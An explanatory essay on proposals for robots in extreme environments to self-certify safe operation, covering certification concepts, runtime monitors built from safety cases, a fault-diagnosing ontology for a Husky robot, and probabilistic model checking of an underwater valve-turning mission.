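# Training robots to self-certify their safe operation: the idea and its limits

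## The proposal that robots certify their own safe operation

A robot certifies itself when it checks, while it works, that it is still operating safely within the limits its certificate covers, and reports the result. *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation* (Robu, Flynn and Lane, 2018), a one-page letter to *Nature*, proposed requiring this of robots in extreme environments, where they inspect oil and gas equipment, monitor offshore wind turbines, survey subsea power networks or maintain nuclear reactors. Operators send robots to these places because a person would be in danger there, so nobody is standing next to the robot to notice when something goes wrong.

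### The 2018 letter

Robots of this kind can learn to adapt how they perform a task when conditions change. Robu and colleagues worried that a robot might learn a flawed model of its environment or a risky behaviour, and so damage itself and the equipment it came to inspect or repair. For example, an underwater robot that has learned in still water how hard to twist a valve handle may snap the handle off when there is a current.

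Their remedy was for the robot to collect data as it carries out its task and check the data against its mission plan, with minimal input from human operators. For the mechanism, they cited *Persistent autonomy* (Lane, Maurelli and colleagues, 2012), which describes PANDORA, a three-year European project on underwater robots that were to work for 12 to 48 hours or longer without a ship overhead. PANDORA's Status Assessment module compares status information from around the robot with the expected results of the planned actions and with the robot's model of the world, to determine whether an action is proceeding satisfactorily or has failed. After a failure, the planning software looks for a way to repair the plan. If it has too little data to find one, it marks areas for the sensors to examine again.

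In 2012 this was a design with early results. The planner ran in a simulator, and the valve-turning experiments used a commercial arm in a laboratory, on dry land. The project mainly measured how seldom an operator had to rescue a stuck robot. It also counted automatic recoveries and correct and incorrect diagnoses of failed tasks. These are good measures of whether a robot gets its work done but weaker measures of safety, because a robot can scrape along a pipeline and still finish the inspection on time without being rescued.

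The letter does not address a further gap between the worry and the remedy. A mission plan lists where the robot should go and what it should do there. If the plan rests on a flawed model of the environment, the robot can follow it exactly and still do harm. If the robot also interprets its sensor data through that flawed model, comparing the data with the plan may reveal no problem. Robu and colleagues did write that advances in robotics must be accompanied by advances in certification techniques. They named Lloyd's Register, which certifies industrial equipment, as one of the bodies beginning to explore how to certify systems that learn.

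### Certification and its vocabulary

Most of the terms come from regulatory practice. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) defines regulations as the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets out to ensure that systems are safe in design and operation. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies with those regulations. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance.

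*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot that patrols four fixed points in a nuclear storage facility, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must visit the points in order, avoid known hot spots and end the mission early if its battery runs low. A law limiting the risk that machines may pose on the site would be a regulation. ISO 10218, which covers safety requirements for industrial robots, is a standard. The robot is certified once an outside body has examined it and found that it complies.

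That body will often work from a safety case. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, describes this as a set of claims, evidence and argument that the certifying authority, or a third party acting for it, evaluates. For the patrol robot, one claim might be that it will not enter a hot spot. Tests of its navigation would be evidence, and the argument would explain why those tests are enough. A safety case also shows the certified limits, which are the conditions and behaviour for which the certifier judged the robot safe enough. Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one, and that it does not guarantee that a system is safe, only that the risk of deploying it is acceptable.

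A runtime monitor is software that compares events in a running system with the system's expected behaviour and acts when the two differ, by logging the event, alerting the user or starting a countermeasure. For example, if a sensor should deliver 20 readings a second and the rate falls to 10, a monitor can flag the sensor as faulty. The patrol robot's supervising controller compares each radiation reading with two thresholds. It slows the robot if the reading is above the lower threshold and halts it if the reading is above the upper one. Once halted, the robot waits for retrieval.

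The monitor may watch a policy, which is the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions and is often a trained neural network. A valve-turning policy, for example, turns camera images and force readings into arm movements.

The robot's report about itself can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a report that the robot is safe when it is not. For example, the patrol robot's radiation sensor sticks at a low value, and the robot reports normal operation from inside a hot spot. A false alarm is a report of danger when the robot is safe, as when one bad reading makes it halt in a harmless corridor. False alarms matter in these settings because somebody may have to go into the facility to fetch the robot.

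Rushby recounts a real case of a missed failure on an airliner. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers control how fuel is pumped between the aircraft's tanks, and the one they rate as healthier sends the commands. Both had known faults, and the "healthier" one could not put its commands onto the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. The crew landed at Amsterdam.

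### Why a single assessment fits adaptive robots badly

According to Fisher and colleagues, current certification often assumes that a system will face a finite set of hazards, which engineers can fully identify beforehand and which will not change over the system's life. These assumptions are nearly true for a welding robot behind a fence. But a robot that makes its own decisions on the seabed can face a practically unlimited number of situations, and if its owner uses it in a way the designer never considered, the original safety analysis is likely to no longer hold. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) surveys examples of standards from several fields and finds that most barely address autonomy or uncertainty, if at all.

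Learning makes the problem worse, because the robot changes after the assessment. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, examined the then forthcoming ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It calls for risk assessment of the finished hardware, software, workplace and task before anyone uses the robot. A robot that learns new tasks from its operator has no finished task to assess. Checking that the operator's demonstration was safe is not enough either. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person. Because the robot's hand had a different grip and structure, it moved quite differently from the human hand, so an assessment of the demonstration might not hold for the learned movement.

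Work from 2026 raises the same difficulty. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for deployed robots, calls it "the static certification problem": a robot that learns on site and receives remote updates may be a substantively different system 90 days after its assessment. *ARC* proposes that the robot's authorisation lapse once current performance data no longer support it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still list certification across a system's whole life as an open research problem for robots and vehicles built around large general-purpose neural networks. They point out that a strong benchmark result for the network does not establish that the machine around it stays within its operating constraints.

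One answer is for people to certify the robot repeatedly. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that designers and regulators keep revising a list of which uses are permitted in which contexts. Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot working below. The connection seldom drops in a suburb, but concrete and steel weaken the signal in a city, so the same drone is more dangerous there. Designers could start with low-risk contexts and gather data before permitting others, or have the drone land only on roofs in the city. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this process with the staged approval of drugs in the United States. Repeated certification can deal with a robot that changes over weeks or months, but not with one whose circumstances change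 in the middle of a dive.

### Just-in-time certification

The idea of moving part of the assessment to run time predates the letter. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) considers software that sets its own configuration late, at installation or even while running. A certifier who examines such software in advance must consider every configuration it might adopt, and testing them all can be very difficult. Rushby proposed automating the check against the requirements and running it when the configuration becomes known, so that it only has to cover the configuration about to take effect.

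Rushby then generalised the idea. Suppose a component must follow a protocol whenever it uses a critical resource. Conventionally, an analyst proves before deployment that the component will always follow it. The just-in-time approach instead generates a monitor from the written protocol, and the monitor blocks any interaction that breaks it. This can be easier, because an analyst working before deployment has to anticipate all possible future states of the system, whereas a run-time check need consider only the states reachable from the present one, and possibly only a short way ahead. Rushby therefore thought that run-time methods could be more credible than the design-time methods they derive from.

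Rushby's condition was that only automated calculations can move to run time, not human judgements. This excludes deciding how much risk to accept near a reactor and whether the list of hazards is complete. A year later, in *Runtime Certification*, he wrote that runtime methods should not replace assurance before deployment. Eder and colleagues also treat these methods as a complement to that assurance when they apply the idea to robots that learn. They suggest that runtime monitors could block unsafe interactions, or that safety constraints could restrict what the robot is able to learn. Their position paper leaves the methods for doing this as research questions.

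In Rushby's scheme, components publish descriptions of their own behaviour for other components to use. He also saw that a faulty component might publish a false description, a problem that bears directly on self-certification. He suggested trusting only components certified to describe themselves accurately even as they degrade, or taking a vote among redundant components. Either way, the grounds for trusting a description come from outside the component that publishes it.

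### What "self" and "certify" mean here

Fisher and colleagues defined self-certification more narrowly than the letter did. For them it covers techniques to "assess whether the system remains within the bounds under which it was certified". A human-controlled process first establishes the limits, and a regulator approves them. The robot then has to detect when it has left those limits, or is in danger of leaving them, and act to keep matters from getting worse. Fisher and colleagues do not expect it to re-certify itself. To monitor the limits, the robot needs an up-to-date description of its own workings and a precise description of the limits, which are two of the four models in their software architecture.

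This retreat is sensible but incomplete. The paper also considers a robot whose circumstances have changed in a way that may not affect safety, and suggests that the robot use self-certification to decide whether to continue or to stop and wait for re-certification. Deciding that crossing a limit is harmless is much closer to the certifier's original judgement than detecting the crossing, which is a comparison.

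The term is also awkward. If certification is the act of an independent body, nothing can certify itself. Fisher and colleagues adapt an existing usage, in which a manufacturer self-certifies by declaring that its own product conforms with regulations. They write that "self" refers both to the robot and to the manufacturer, on whose behalf the robot certifies. On that reading, the robot's report is in effect a statement by the company that built it, which has an interest in keeping the robot at work. Calling the activity compliance monitoring would have avoided the confusion. *A Review* (2021), a survey of robotics in offshore wind, uses "self-certification" even more loosely, for live data that a robot could supply without ever having had a certificate. The data covers the robot's capabilities and faults, and a remote operator can use it to plan maintenance or send out a second robot.

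Some later designs bring back the independent party. *Certified Control* (2021) describes an architecture for self-driving vehicles in which the main controller must submit evidence that each proposed action is safe, and a separate monitor checks the evidence before the action goes ahead. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking a robot's monitors to its safety case, so that a violated assumption reopens the claim that depended on it. People would review the high-stakes claims manually. So far, they have worked out only the pre-deployment part of their framework.

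### Three claims a robot might make

Behind the single word "safe" a robot's report could be asserting any of three things, and they call for very different amounts of evidence. The most modest is "I am within my limits". Rushby's 2008 paper offers a way to make it exact. He writes the core of a safety case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the design of the system, R is the safety requirement, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which one can prove that S satisfies R. A robot that reports "I am within my limits" is claiming that these assumptions hold at that moment. The patrol robot can easily check some of them, such as the battery charge, but others are hard to check. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after its motion-sensing unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software was written on the assumption that at most one would be faulty.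 Rushby judges that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because one cannot always detect that a component is faulty. The robot's report can also be false even when there is no danger, since a broken assumption may not matter for what the robot is doing at the time.

"This mission will probably end safely" is a forecast, so a robot needs a model of what could happen next and how likely it is. The patrol robot may be within every limit now but have too little charge to reach its last waypoint if it has to take a detour. The delivery drone may have a perfect connection at take-off and lose it over the city. One safe mission does not show that the forecast was right. Only a series of missions can show whether the robot is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its missions end safely.

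The claim "I am safe" has no such qualification. It requires that the certified limits were the right ones, that nobody overlooked a hazard, and that the robot's sensors and software are sound enough for its report to be believed. No regulator claims this much when it certifies a machine. Yet of the three claims, this one is closest to the letter's wording, which calls for robots to certify "that they can operate safely". The check described in the letter, which compares data against a mission plan, does not by itself establish even that a robot is within its certified limits.

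## Monitoring whether a robot is still within its certified limits

A robot can check itself against its certified limits only if someone has written them in a form its software can use. The mission plan in the 2018 letter does not include limits in that form. Later that year Robu and Flynn, who co-wrote the letter, joined Fisher and colleagues in describing a software architecture that would include them, built around a decision-making program and four models. They worked through an example on paper and left building the system to future work.

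### The four models

The agent is the central component, the software that makes the high-level decisions an operator or pilot would otherwise make. Fisher and colleagues want it to be able to explain why it chose one option over another, and want engineers to be able to prove mathematically that it chooses correctly. The agent consults the four models before it acts.

The safety model holds the robot's certified limits, which engineers extract from the safety case used for certification. The safety case records the assumptions, expectations and mitigations that made the risk acceptable, and engineers put these into a form the agent can query. In aerospace, much of this material already exists because certification requires a rigorous safety assessment while the aircraft is being built. The model has to cover the robot and its surroundings. It also has to cover the consequences of doing nothing,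 not just of acting, because stopping can be the most dangerous response for a drone, for example.

The self model describes the robot: its components, how they fit together and how each should behave. It starts from the engineering design, ideally in a formal notation, but has to change as the robot wears. To track this wear, the architecture relies on prognostics, methods for estimating how much useful life a component has left. An arm that has lost some positioning accuracy, for example, may no longer be fit for a delicate inspection.

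The task model contains the robot's goals, tasks and schedule, such as which turbines and pipelines it has to inspect. A planner combines it with the safety model, which sets the boundaries, and the self model, which shows what the robot can currently do. The interaction model covers how the robot should deal with operators and other people, including inspectors, and what it must tell them. It has to be based on a study of the users and the site. In these terms, the letter's comparison of data with a mission plan uses only the task model.

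### A drone with a damaged antenna

The worked example is a small drone that must report its flight status to the user, through a ground station, at least once a second. The interaction model contains this rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen:

□ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond with its subscript means "at some point within one second". The rule therefore requires that, at every moment of the flight, the drone will send its status to the user within the next second, so a gap of 1.3 seconds clearly violates it.

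The self model contains a description of the antenna:

working(antenna) ⇔ send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user)

The antenna is working if, and only if, the drone can both send information to the user and receive information from the user. Now suppose something damages the antenna. The architecture responds as follows:

1. The drone's health monitoring detects the damage and updates the self model, and the agent adds "the antenna is not working" to its stored beliefs.
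2. A runtime monitor attached to the safety model infers that the drone cannot send anything to the user.
3. Without sending, the drone cannot meet the once-a-second rule, so the monitor tells the agent that there is a safety-critical communication failure.
4. The agent assesses how serious the failure is and chooses a response.

If the antenna has lost only its ability to receive, the drone can still satisfy the rule by sending its status. Otherwise, the agent can search the self model for another way to comply, perhaps by reconfiguring the software. If the failure can't be repaired, the drone may have to make an emergency landing.

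Step 2 contains a mistake in logic. If a working antenna is one that can both send and receive, then a broken antenna has lost at least one of these abilities, and not necessarily the ability to send:

¬working(antenna) ⇒ ¬send(x, user) ∨ ¬receive(y, user)

Fisher and colleagues in effect allow for this when they let the agent discover that only reception has failed. The mistake leads to a false alarm, which the agent can correct, and it is easy to fix by giving the self model separate entries for sending and receiving. A similar mistake in another rule could lead to a missed alarm. Twelve specialists made this one in an example with only two formulas, so people can also make such mistakes in a safety model with hundreds of rules.

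The rule about flight status also has a gap, because it requires the drone to send messages but doesn't require anyone to receive them. A drone with a loose antenna might pass every message to its radio on schedule while nothing reaches the ground, and if the software counts that as sending, the drone still complies. Engineers could require an acknowledgement from the ground station instead. But then a drone that had lost only reception could no longer show that it was complying, and the rule would provide no basis for choosing to keep sending rather than land.

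### A sensor that reports on time but wrongly

The same kind of comparison works for individual components. The self model might record that a sensor should deliver 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. The agent can then notify the operator, change the mission, disregard the sensor's output or rely on other sensors. This check is simple because it requires no knowledge of what the sensor is measuring.

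A sensor that has lost its calibration and delivers 20 wrong updates a second is harder to catch. Fisher and colleagues suggest that if the self model also describes the form of data to expect, the agent "might again recognise the problem". That will catch a radiation sensor that returns negative numbers. But if the sensor on the patrol robot in the nuclear store read a third too low, its readings would look smooth and plausible, and the robot would not halt until the true radiation level was 1.5 times its halting threshold.

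To catch this fault, the robot needs to compare the readings with something else, such as another sensor or a map of the levels expected at each point. Using a map means assuming that those levels don't change. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material, on the assumption that radiation levels there stay stable once the robot has entered. If a reading then differs from the map, either the sensor is faulty or the room has changed. The robot can't tell which from the comparison, but in either case it should no longer report that it is within its limits, which is all this kind of monitoring has to establish.

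### Turning a safety case into monitors

That inspection robot was one of four cases discussed at a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, among them the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority. Participants wanted a safety case to state its assumptions explicitly, including those about what the system can do and about its environment. These assumptions are the natural starting point for monitors. An engineer restates an assumption as a precise property and writes software that checks incoming data against that property.

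The restating is the difficult part. A human assessor can understand "Radiation levels stay stable", but a monitor needs a number. An engineer might decide that no reading should differ by more than 20 per cent from the last survey, yet the safety case may give no basis for choosing 20 rather than 10 or 50. For reasons like this, Fisher and colleagues expected to write the first monitors by hand. They thought extracting monitors automatically from safety cases, which are large, informal documents, would be extremely complex. They did not know whether the documents would contain enough detail, whether the relevant information would always be in the same place, or what notation and file format it would be in. The monitors must also capture all the key constraints without overloading the robot's computer, and the regulator has to accept the method.

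A later paper, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), makes the translation more systematic by listing five things to specify for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. The deadline is easy to forget, but detecting a weak battery doesn't help if the robot has already gone too far to return.

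*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2026) describes another method, which is to systematically challenge the claims in a safety case, ask what evidence would count against each one, and have the robot watch for that evidence. If the claim is that the robot can always determine its position, counter-evidence might be a growing difference between the position estimates from its wheel counters and its laser scanner. This is a better way to decide what to monitor than searching the safety case for assumptions, because its writers may not have noticed every assumption they made.

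Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a design that ties monitors to the safety case. Each monitored claim has a machine-readable tag with the condition to check and an identifier that links the claim to the robot's logs. The tags would save people from searching the whole safety case after every alarm, though someone would still have to write the conditions. The design also includes a monitor for the confidence placed in a claim, which would reopen the claim for review if its score fell below a set level, such as 0.95.

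A small monitor is much easier to verify than the robot it monitors. One standard technique is model checking, in which a program checks every possible execution of a model of the system for violations of a requirement. Model checking can't verify a complete robot in the open world, because no finite model can describe the world accurately. But it can work for a monitor such as the patrol robot's supervising controller, which has only a few modes. A model checker can establish whether any sequence of readings would let the robot drive off again after an emergency halt.

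Such a proof of the monitor's logic can show that the robot halts whenever the reading exceeds the threshold, but not that the reading is correct or the threshold well chosen. It provides less assurance if one fault can disable both the monitor and the robot's main controller. Fisher and colleagues also propose checking the whole architecture against a model in which any subsystem may fail at any time. This would test the agent's responses to many combinations of failures, but only of failures included in the model.

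### A robot that diagnoses its own faults

The closest thing to a working version comes from Robu and Flynn's group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In *Reliability and Safety of Autonomous Systems Based on Semantic Modelling for Self-Certification*, Zaki, Dunnigan and colleagues (2021) built a reliability ontology for a Husky, a commercial wheeled robot, with help from an expert on its hardware. The ontology is a structured description of the robot's components, the states each can be in, and how a fault in one can affect another.

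The ontology lists each critical component's possible states and the events that move it between them. Some states, such as "high temperature", come from sensors. Normal states, such as "ready", come from the datasheet, and others, such as "ageing" or "broken", come from experience. Links between states are graded by certainty, from "must cause" down to "could cause". About once a second, the robot's software loads new data into the ontology, and rules compare the data with reference values, usually from the datasheets. If a rule detects that the motor is too hot, for example, the ontology records the new state and a reasoning program follows the links to look for a cause.

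In one example from Zaki and colleagues, a robot's motor is hot. Either a hot motor driver (the electronics that power the motor) or a stuck wheel may have heated it. The motor may also heat the driver, and the wheel has no sensor. When the motor and driver are both hot and the program can infer nothing about the wheel, Zaki and colleagues take this to confirm that the driver heated the motor, though they concede that the heat might have travelled the other way. Under the causal links they assume, a stuck wheel could also heat the motor, which could then heat the driver, so the readings fit a stuck wheel equally well. Having no information about the wheel is not evidence that it is turning. The difference may matter in practice, since resting the robot may cool an overheated driver but won't free a jammed wheel.

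They tested the ontology on live missions of 5 to 30 minutes in a space built to resemble a confined offshore site, and induced faults at random intervals. It passed all five test cases, which included predicting low battery voltage and identifying a possible problem with the unsensed wheel. These results show that the mechanism works, but five cases are far too few to estimate how often it would miss a fault. They also measured a reasoning time of 10 milliseconds, but they did this after the mission by running recorded data on a separate computer, so it is weak evidence of how fast the ontology would run on a robot whose own processor is busy.

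*Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's larger demonstration, in which a busy processor was one of the faults. A Husky robot with two arms drove around an onshore training facility laid out like an offshore substation and carried out two radar inspections. On the way back, extra code simulated three faults. The ontology had a warning threshold and a fault threshold for each. Crossing the warning threshold alerted the operator, who could end the mission, while crossing the fault threshold stopped the robot automatically. The hot motor and the busy processor produced warnings, and the robot carried on. The low battery crossed its fault threshold, so the robot stopped where it was and waited for recovery. The operator could follow this on a live digital model of the robot, which showed the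 faulty part in red.

Mitchell and colleagues call this self-certification and conclude that the framework "ensures safety" in the move to full autonomy. Three simulated faults, chosen by the people who built the detector, are not enough evidence for that claim. The demonstration also tested something narrower than compliance with certified limits. Its thresholds came from datasheets and operators' settings. There was no certificate to take them from, because autonomous systems had no equivalent of the European CE mark, as Zaki and colleagues note. The group built much of the self model described in the 2018 architecture but very little of the safety model, which matters because a Husky with no faults can still crush a cable.

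Mitchell and colleagues admit that an experienced operator who sets unsuitable thresholds could put the mission ahead of the robot's condition. They also describe a more ambitious stage, "Adapt and Thrive", but only as a proposal. In this stage, the robot would assess unforeseen circumstances and suggest changes to its mission.

### Hazards nobody listed

A monitor derived from a safety case can check only for dangers that somebody thought of. Suppose the patrol robot drives through a puddle of contaminated water and tracks it into clean corridors. The robot keeps to its route, its radiation readings stay below both thresholds and its battery is charged. If the safety case does not mention puddles, the robot will correctly report that it is within its limits while it spreads the contamination. The regulators' workshop identified this as a general difficulty, because the description of where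 and how a robot may operate has to be complete as well as correct.

Monitoring for general signs of trouble can help a little. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for gradual changes such as repeated replanning, longer task times, a weakening grip or more frequent human intervention. These may show that safety margins are shrinking even when no single event counts as a failure. An underwater robot with fishing line slowly winding around its thruster would probably take longer over each task, so monitoring might catch the problem even if nobody had listed fishing line as a hazard. It would not catch the contaminated wheels, because they do not worsen the robot's performance.

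### Rules that resist precise wording

Some sensible rules, such as "Do not alarm people", cannot be monitored directly. No sensor measures alarm, so an engineer might substitute a minimum distance of five metres and a maximum speed. The robot could obey both limits and still frighten a worker by following her down a dark corridor. It would also report a violation whenever a technician walked up to inspect it, even though nobody was alarmed. A formal proof that the monitor works correctly would cover only the distance and speed limits, not whether people are alarmed. Fisher and colleagues accept that formal verification of the interaction model is not feasible, and would rely on testing and user trials instead.

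Physical conditions can be vague too. If a drone's certificate excludes heavy rain, its monitor has to classify the rain as heavy or not, using sensors that the rain may affect. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating the performance of machine-learning components in different situations, points out that it may be uncertain whether a system is in rain or darkness. Monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, which hides this uncertainty and gives the operator no probability of failure.

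### Models that have gone out of date

A datasheet describes a component when it is new, so after two years offshore a battery may hold much less charge than its datasheet states, and a rule based on the original capacity could allow a mission from which the robot cannot return. Repairs and reconfiguration cause similar problems, and Fisher and colleagues propose that engineers verify the system again after each change, using the new component's specification. The safety case must be kept up to date too, but Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that this work is still largely manual, costly and prone to error, so the documents on which the monitors are based are likely to lag behind changes to the robot.

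A robot could update its models from its own data. Zaki and colleagues suggest, as future work, that machine learning could supply new rules for the ontology. Such updates would help with ordinary ageing, but they could also teach the robot to treat a developing fault as normal. If a motor runs one degree hotter each week and the expected temperature rises with it, the motor never looks too hot. At least some reference values therefore have to stay fixed until a person reviews them.

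Updating one model without the others is also dangerous. Fisher and colleagues describe consistency between the models used in verification as an open question. Suppose a technician fits a robot with a heavier arm and enters the new weight in the self model, but the safety model still contains a stopping distance calculated for the old arm. Every component behaves as the self model predicts, and the robot keeps the distance from the reactor wall that the safety model requires, so it reports that it is within its limits even though it cannot stop in time.

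## Calculating the chance of failure during a mission

Monitoring can establish that a robot is within its certified limits now. To forecast whether its mission will probably end safely, the robot also needs an estimate of how likely each mishap is and a way to combine these estimates into a chance of failure for the whole mission. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this for an underwater robot that searches for a panel of valves and turns the handles. The example comes from PANDORA, the European project that Robu and Flynn had cited in *Nature*.

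### A mission as a Markov chain

The method starts with a Markov chain, which describes a mission as a series of steps between a limited number of states. The chain has a set of states S, a starting state s₁, a table of probabilities P, and labels such as "unsafe" or "failure" for the states. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability that a robot now in state s will be in state s′ one step later. The robot may also stay where it is, and the probabilities for each state add up to 1:

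∑ P(s, s′) = 1, summing over all s′

The main assumption is that the robot's next state depends only on its present one, not on how it got there. A robot that has just entered muddy water therefore has the same chance of damaging its propeller in the next step as one that has spent an hour there.

Zhao and colleagues used six states in three layers. The top layer covers normal operation, which consists of searching for the valves, having found them, and having completed the mission. The middle layer is for unsafe states, in this case low visibility in muddy water. The bottom layer is for failures, including catastrophic ones such as puncturing a pipeline. A robot in muddy water may return to its normal search or fail, for instance because its propeller is more likely to malfunction there. Engineers could take the top layer from the model the robot's planning software already uses. They would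 get the other two from conventional safety analysis, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

The probabilities also depend on the robot's policy. In the simulations, a robot searching at speed 1 finds the valves with a probability of 0.05 per step and runs into mud with a probability of 0.2. At speed 2 the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.1. If the policy selects speed 1 three times out of four, the overall probabilities are:

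- finding the valves: 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.045
- running into mud: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.175

If the robot learns to prefer speed 2, the software can recalculate these figures from the new policy. The method can therefore still be used when the robot changes its behaviour, as long as the robot keeps to the states and actions in the model.

### What a model checker calculates

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to behave in a particular way, whereas the ordinary model checking that suits the patrol robot's supervising controller gives a yes or no answer. An engineer writes the question in temporal logic, and a program such as PRISM or Storm works out the answer from a model of the system. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews 25 years of uses, which include checking two airbag designs against safety standards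 and estimating the probability that a pacemaker works correctly.

In the valve-turning model, state 6 is catastrophic failure, and the question about it is:

P=? [ true U (s = 6) ]

U means "until", and "true" places no condition on the states along the way, so the formula represents the probability that the robot ever reaches state 6. Replacing 6 with 3 gives the probability that it completes the mission. The software calculates both probabilities before launch, starting from the search state, and recalculates them during the mission from the robot's current state.

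A smaller model with round numbers shows how the calculation works. In clear water, the robot finds the valves with probability a = 0.05 at each step, which ends the danger, or enters mud with probability b = 0.2. In mud, it returns to clear water with probability v = 0.3 or suffers a catastrophe with probability x = 0.001. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Let C be the probability that a robot now in clear water eventually suffers a catastrophe, and M the same probability for a robot now in mud. Each is an average over the possible next steps:

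C = 0.75 C + 0.2 M

M = 0.001 + 0.3 C + 0.699 M

The solution is C ≈ 0.013. This is 13 times the risk of a single step in mud, because the robot spends about 13 steps in mud during an average mission.

Solving the same equations with letters in place of numbers gives a formula:

C = bx / (av + (a + b)x)

A computer can derive a formula for the chance of failure before launch, so that during the mission the robot only has to insert its latest estimates. Zhao and colleagues chose this approach, called parametric model checking, to save time and power on board. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes the same division of work for a robot that helps people get dressed and must respond to their movements in real time.

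The formula is also useful when the robot has a range for each probability instead of a single value. The risk C rises with b and x and falls with a and v, so its highest possible value comes from the highest b and x and the lowest a and v.

### Updating the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues expect engineers to know most of the probabilities in a real model already, for example from studies of how components wear. The robot estimates the rest as it works. For common events it uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it as data arrive. Suppose experts estimate a probability at p₀ and consider their estimate worth n₀ observations. If the robot then takes n steps from a state, and k of them lead to the outcome in question, the new estimate is:

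(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Experts may find it hard to justify exact values for p₀ and n₀. The method therefore lets them give a range for each and calculates the lowest and highest estimates that could result. For the chance of finding the valves at speed 1, the prior range was 0.01 to 0.1, worth between 100 and 300 observations. Over 49 simulated missions, the robot took 1,566 search steps at this speed and found the valves 85 times:

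- lowest estimate: (300 × 0.01 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) ≈ 0.047
- highest estimate: (300 × 0.1 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) ≈ 0.062

The true value in the simulation, 0.05, lies between them.

The width of such a range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. Zhao and colleagues write that it measures the estimation error, which is only partly right because the width doesn't include the effect of chance on the data. For another transition in the model, the prior range included the true value of 0.001, but the range after 49 missions was 0.0014 to 0.0032. The transition probably happened, by chance, slightly more often than its probability would suggest.

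### Failures that almost never happen

This way of estimating does not work for catastrophic failures. In a carefully designed robot, the chance of catastrophe at each step in an unsafe state may be between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so there are almost no catastrophes to count. If one does happen, engineers will normally redesign the robot, and the old data will no longer describe it. The robot will therefore nearly always have a record with no catastrophes. An estimate based on that record alone would be zero. Any other estimate depends heavily on the prior, and there are no failure data to correct a bad prior.

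Zhao and colleagues turned to conservative Bayesian inference, a method that other researchers had developed for safety-critical software. The experts supply only one number, θ, which is their confidence that the probability of catastrophe, x, is exactly zero. The method assumes the worst about everything they leave unsaid:

1. If each transition has a probability x of ending in catastrophe, the probability of n transitions without one is (1 − x)ⁿ.
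2. Many priors are consistent with the experts' statement. The one that gives the highest estimate places all the remaining confidence, 1 − θ, on a single value q.
3. With this prior, the estimate of x after n failure-free transitions is (1 − θ)q(1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).
4. Dropping the second term of the denominator makes the result slightly larger, which is an error on the safe side, and leaves q(1 − q)ⁿ as the only part that depends on q.
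5. If q is large, the clean record would be very unlikely, and if q is tiny, it adds little to the estimate. The worst value is in between, at q = 1/(n + 1), which describes a robot that fails about once in as many transitions as it has made so far.

Substituting this value gives the bound:

estimate of x ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and n = 999, the bound is about 4.1 in 100,000. The last factor quickly approaches about 0.37 as n grows, so doubling the number of failure-free transitions roughly halves the bound, and showing that a failure is extremely rare takes a very long record. The bound also depends heavily on the experts' confidence. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the bound nine times higher, at 37 in 100,000, while raising it to 0.99 reduces the bound to about 0.4 in 100,000. The robot's record does not show which of these confidence levels was justified.

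### Forty-nine simulated missions

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, although their abstract says that they use data from a real-world deployment of underwater vehicles. They set "true" probabilities based on information from PANDORA, generated 49 missions in PRISM, and used the results to make a forecast for a 50th.

The forecast put the robot's probability of completing the mission between 0.857 and 0.961, and its probability of suffering a catastrophe between 0.0008 and 0.00155. Most other missions would end in less serious failures. A robot that dives once a day would therefore suffer about one catastrophe every 1.8 to 3.4 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot might hit, which the model does not cover.

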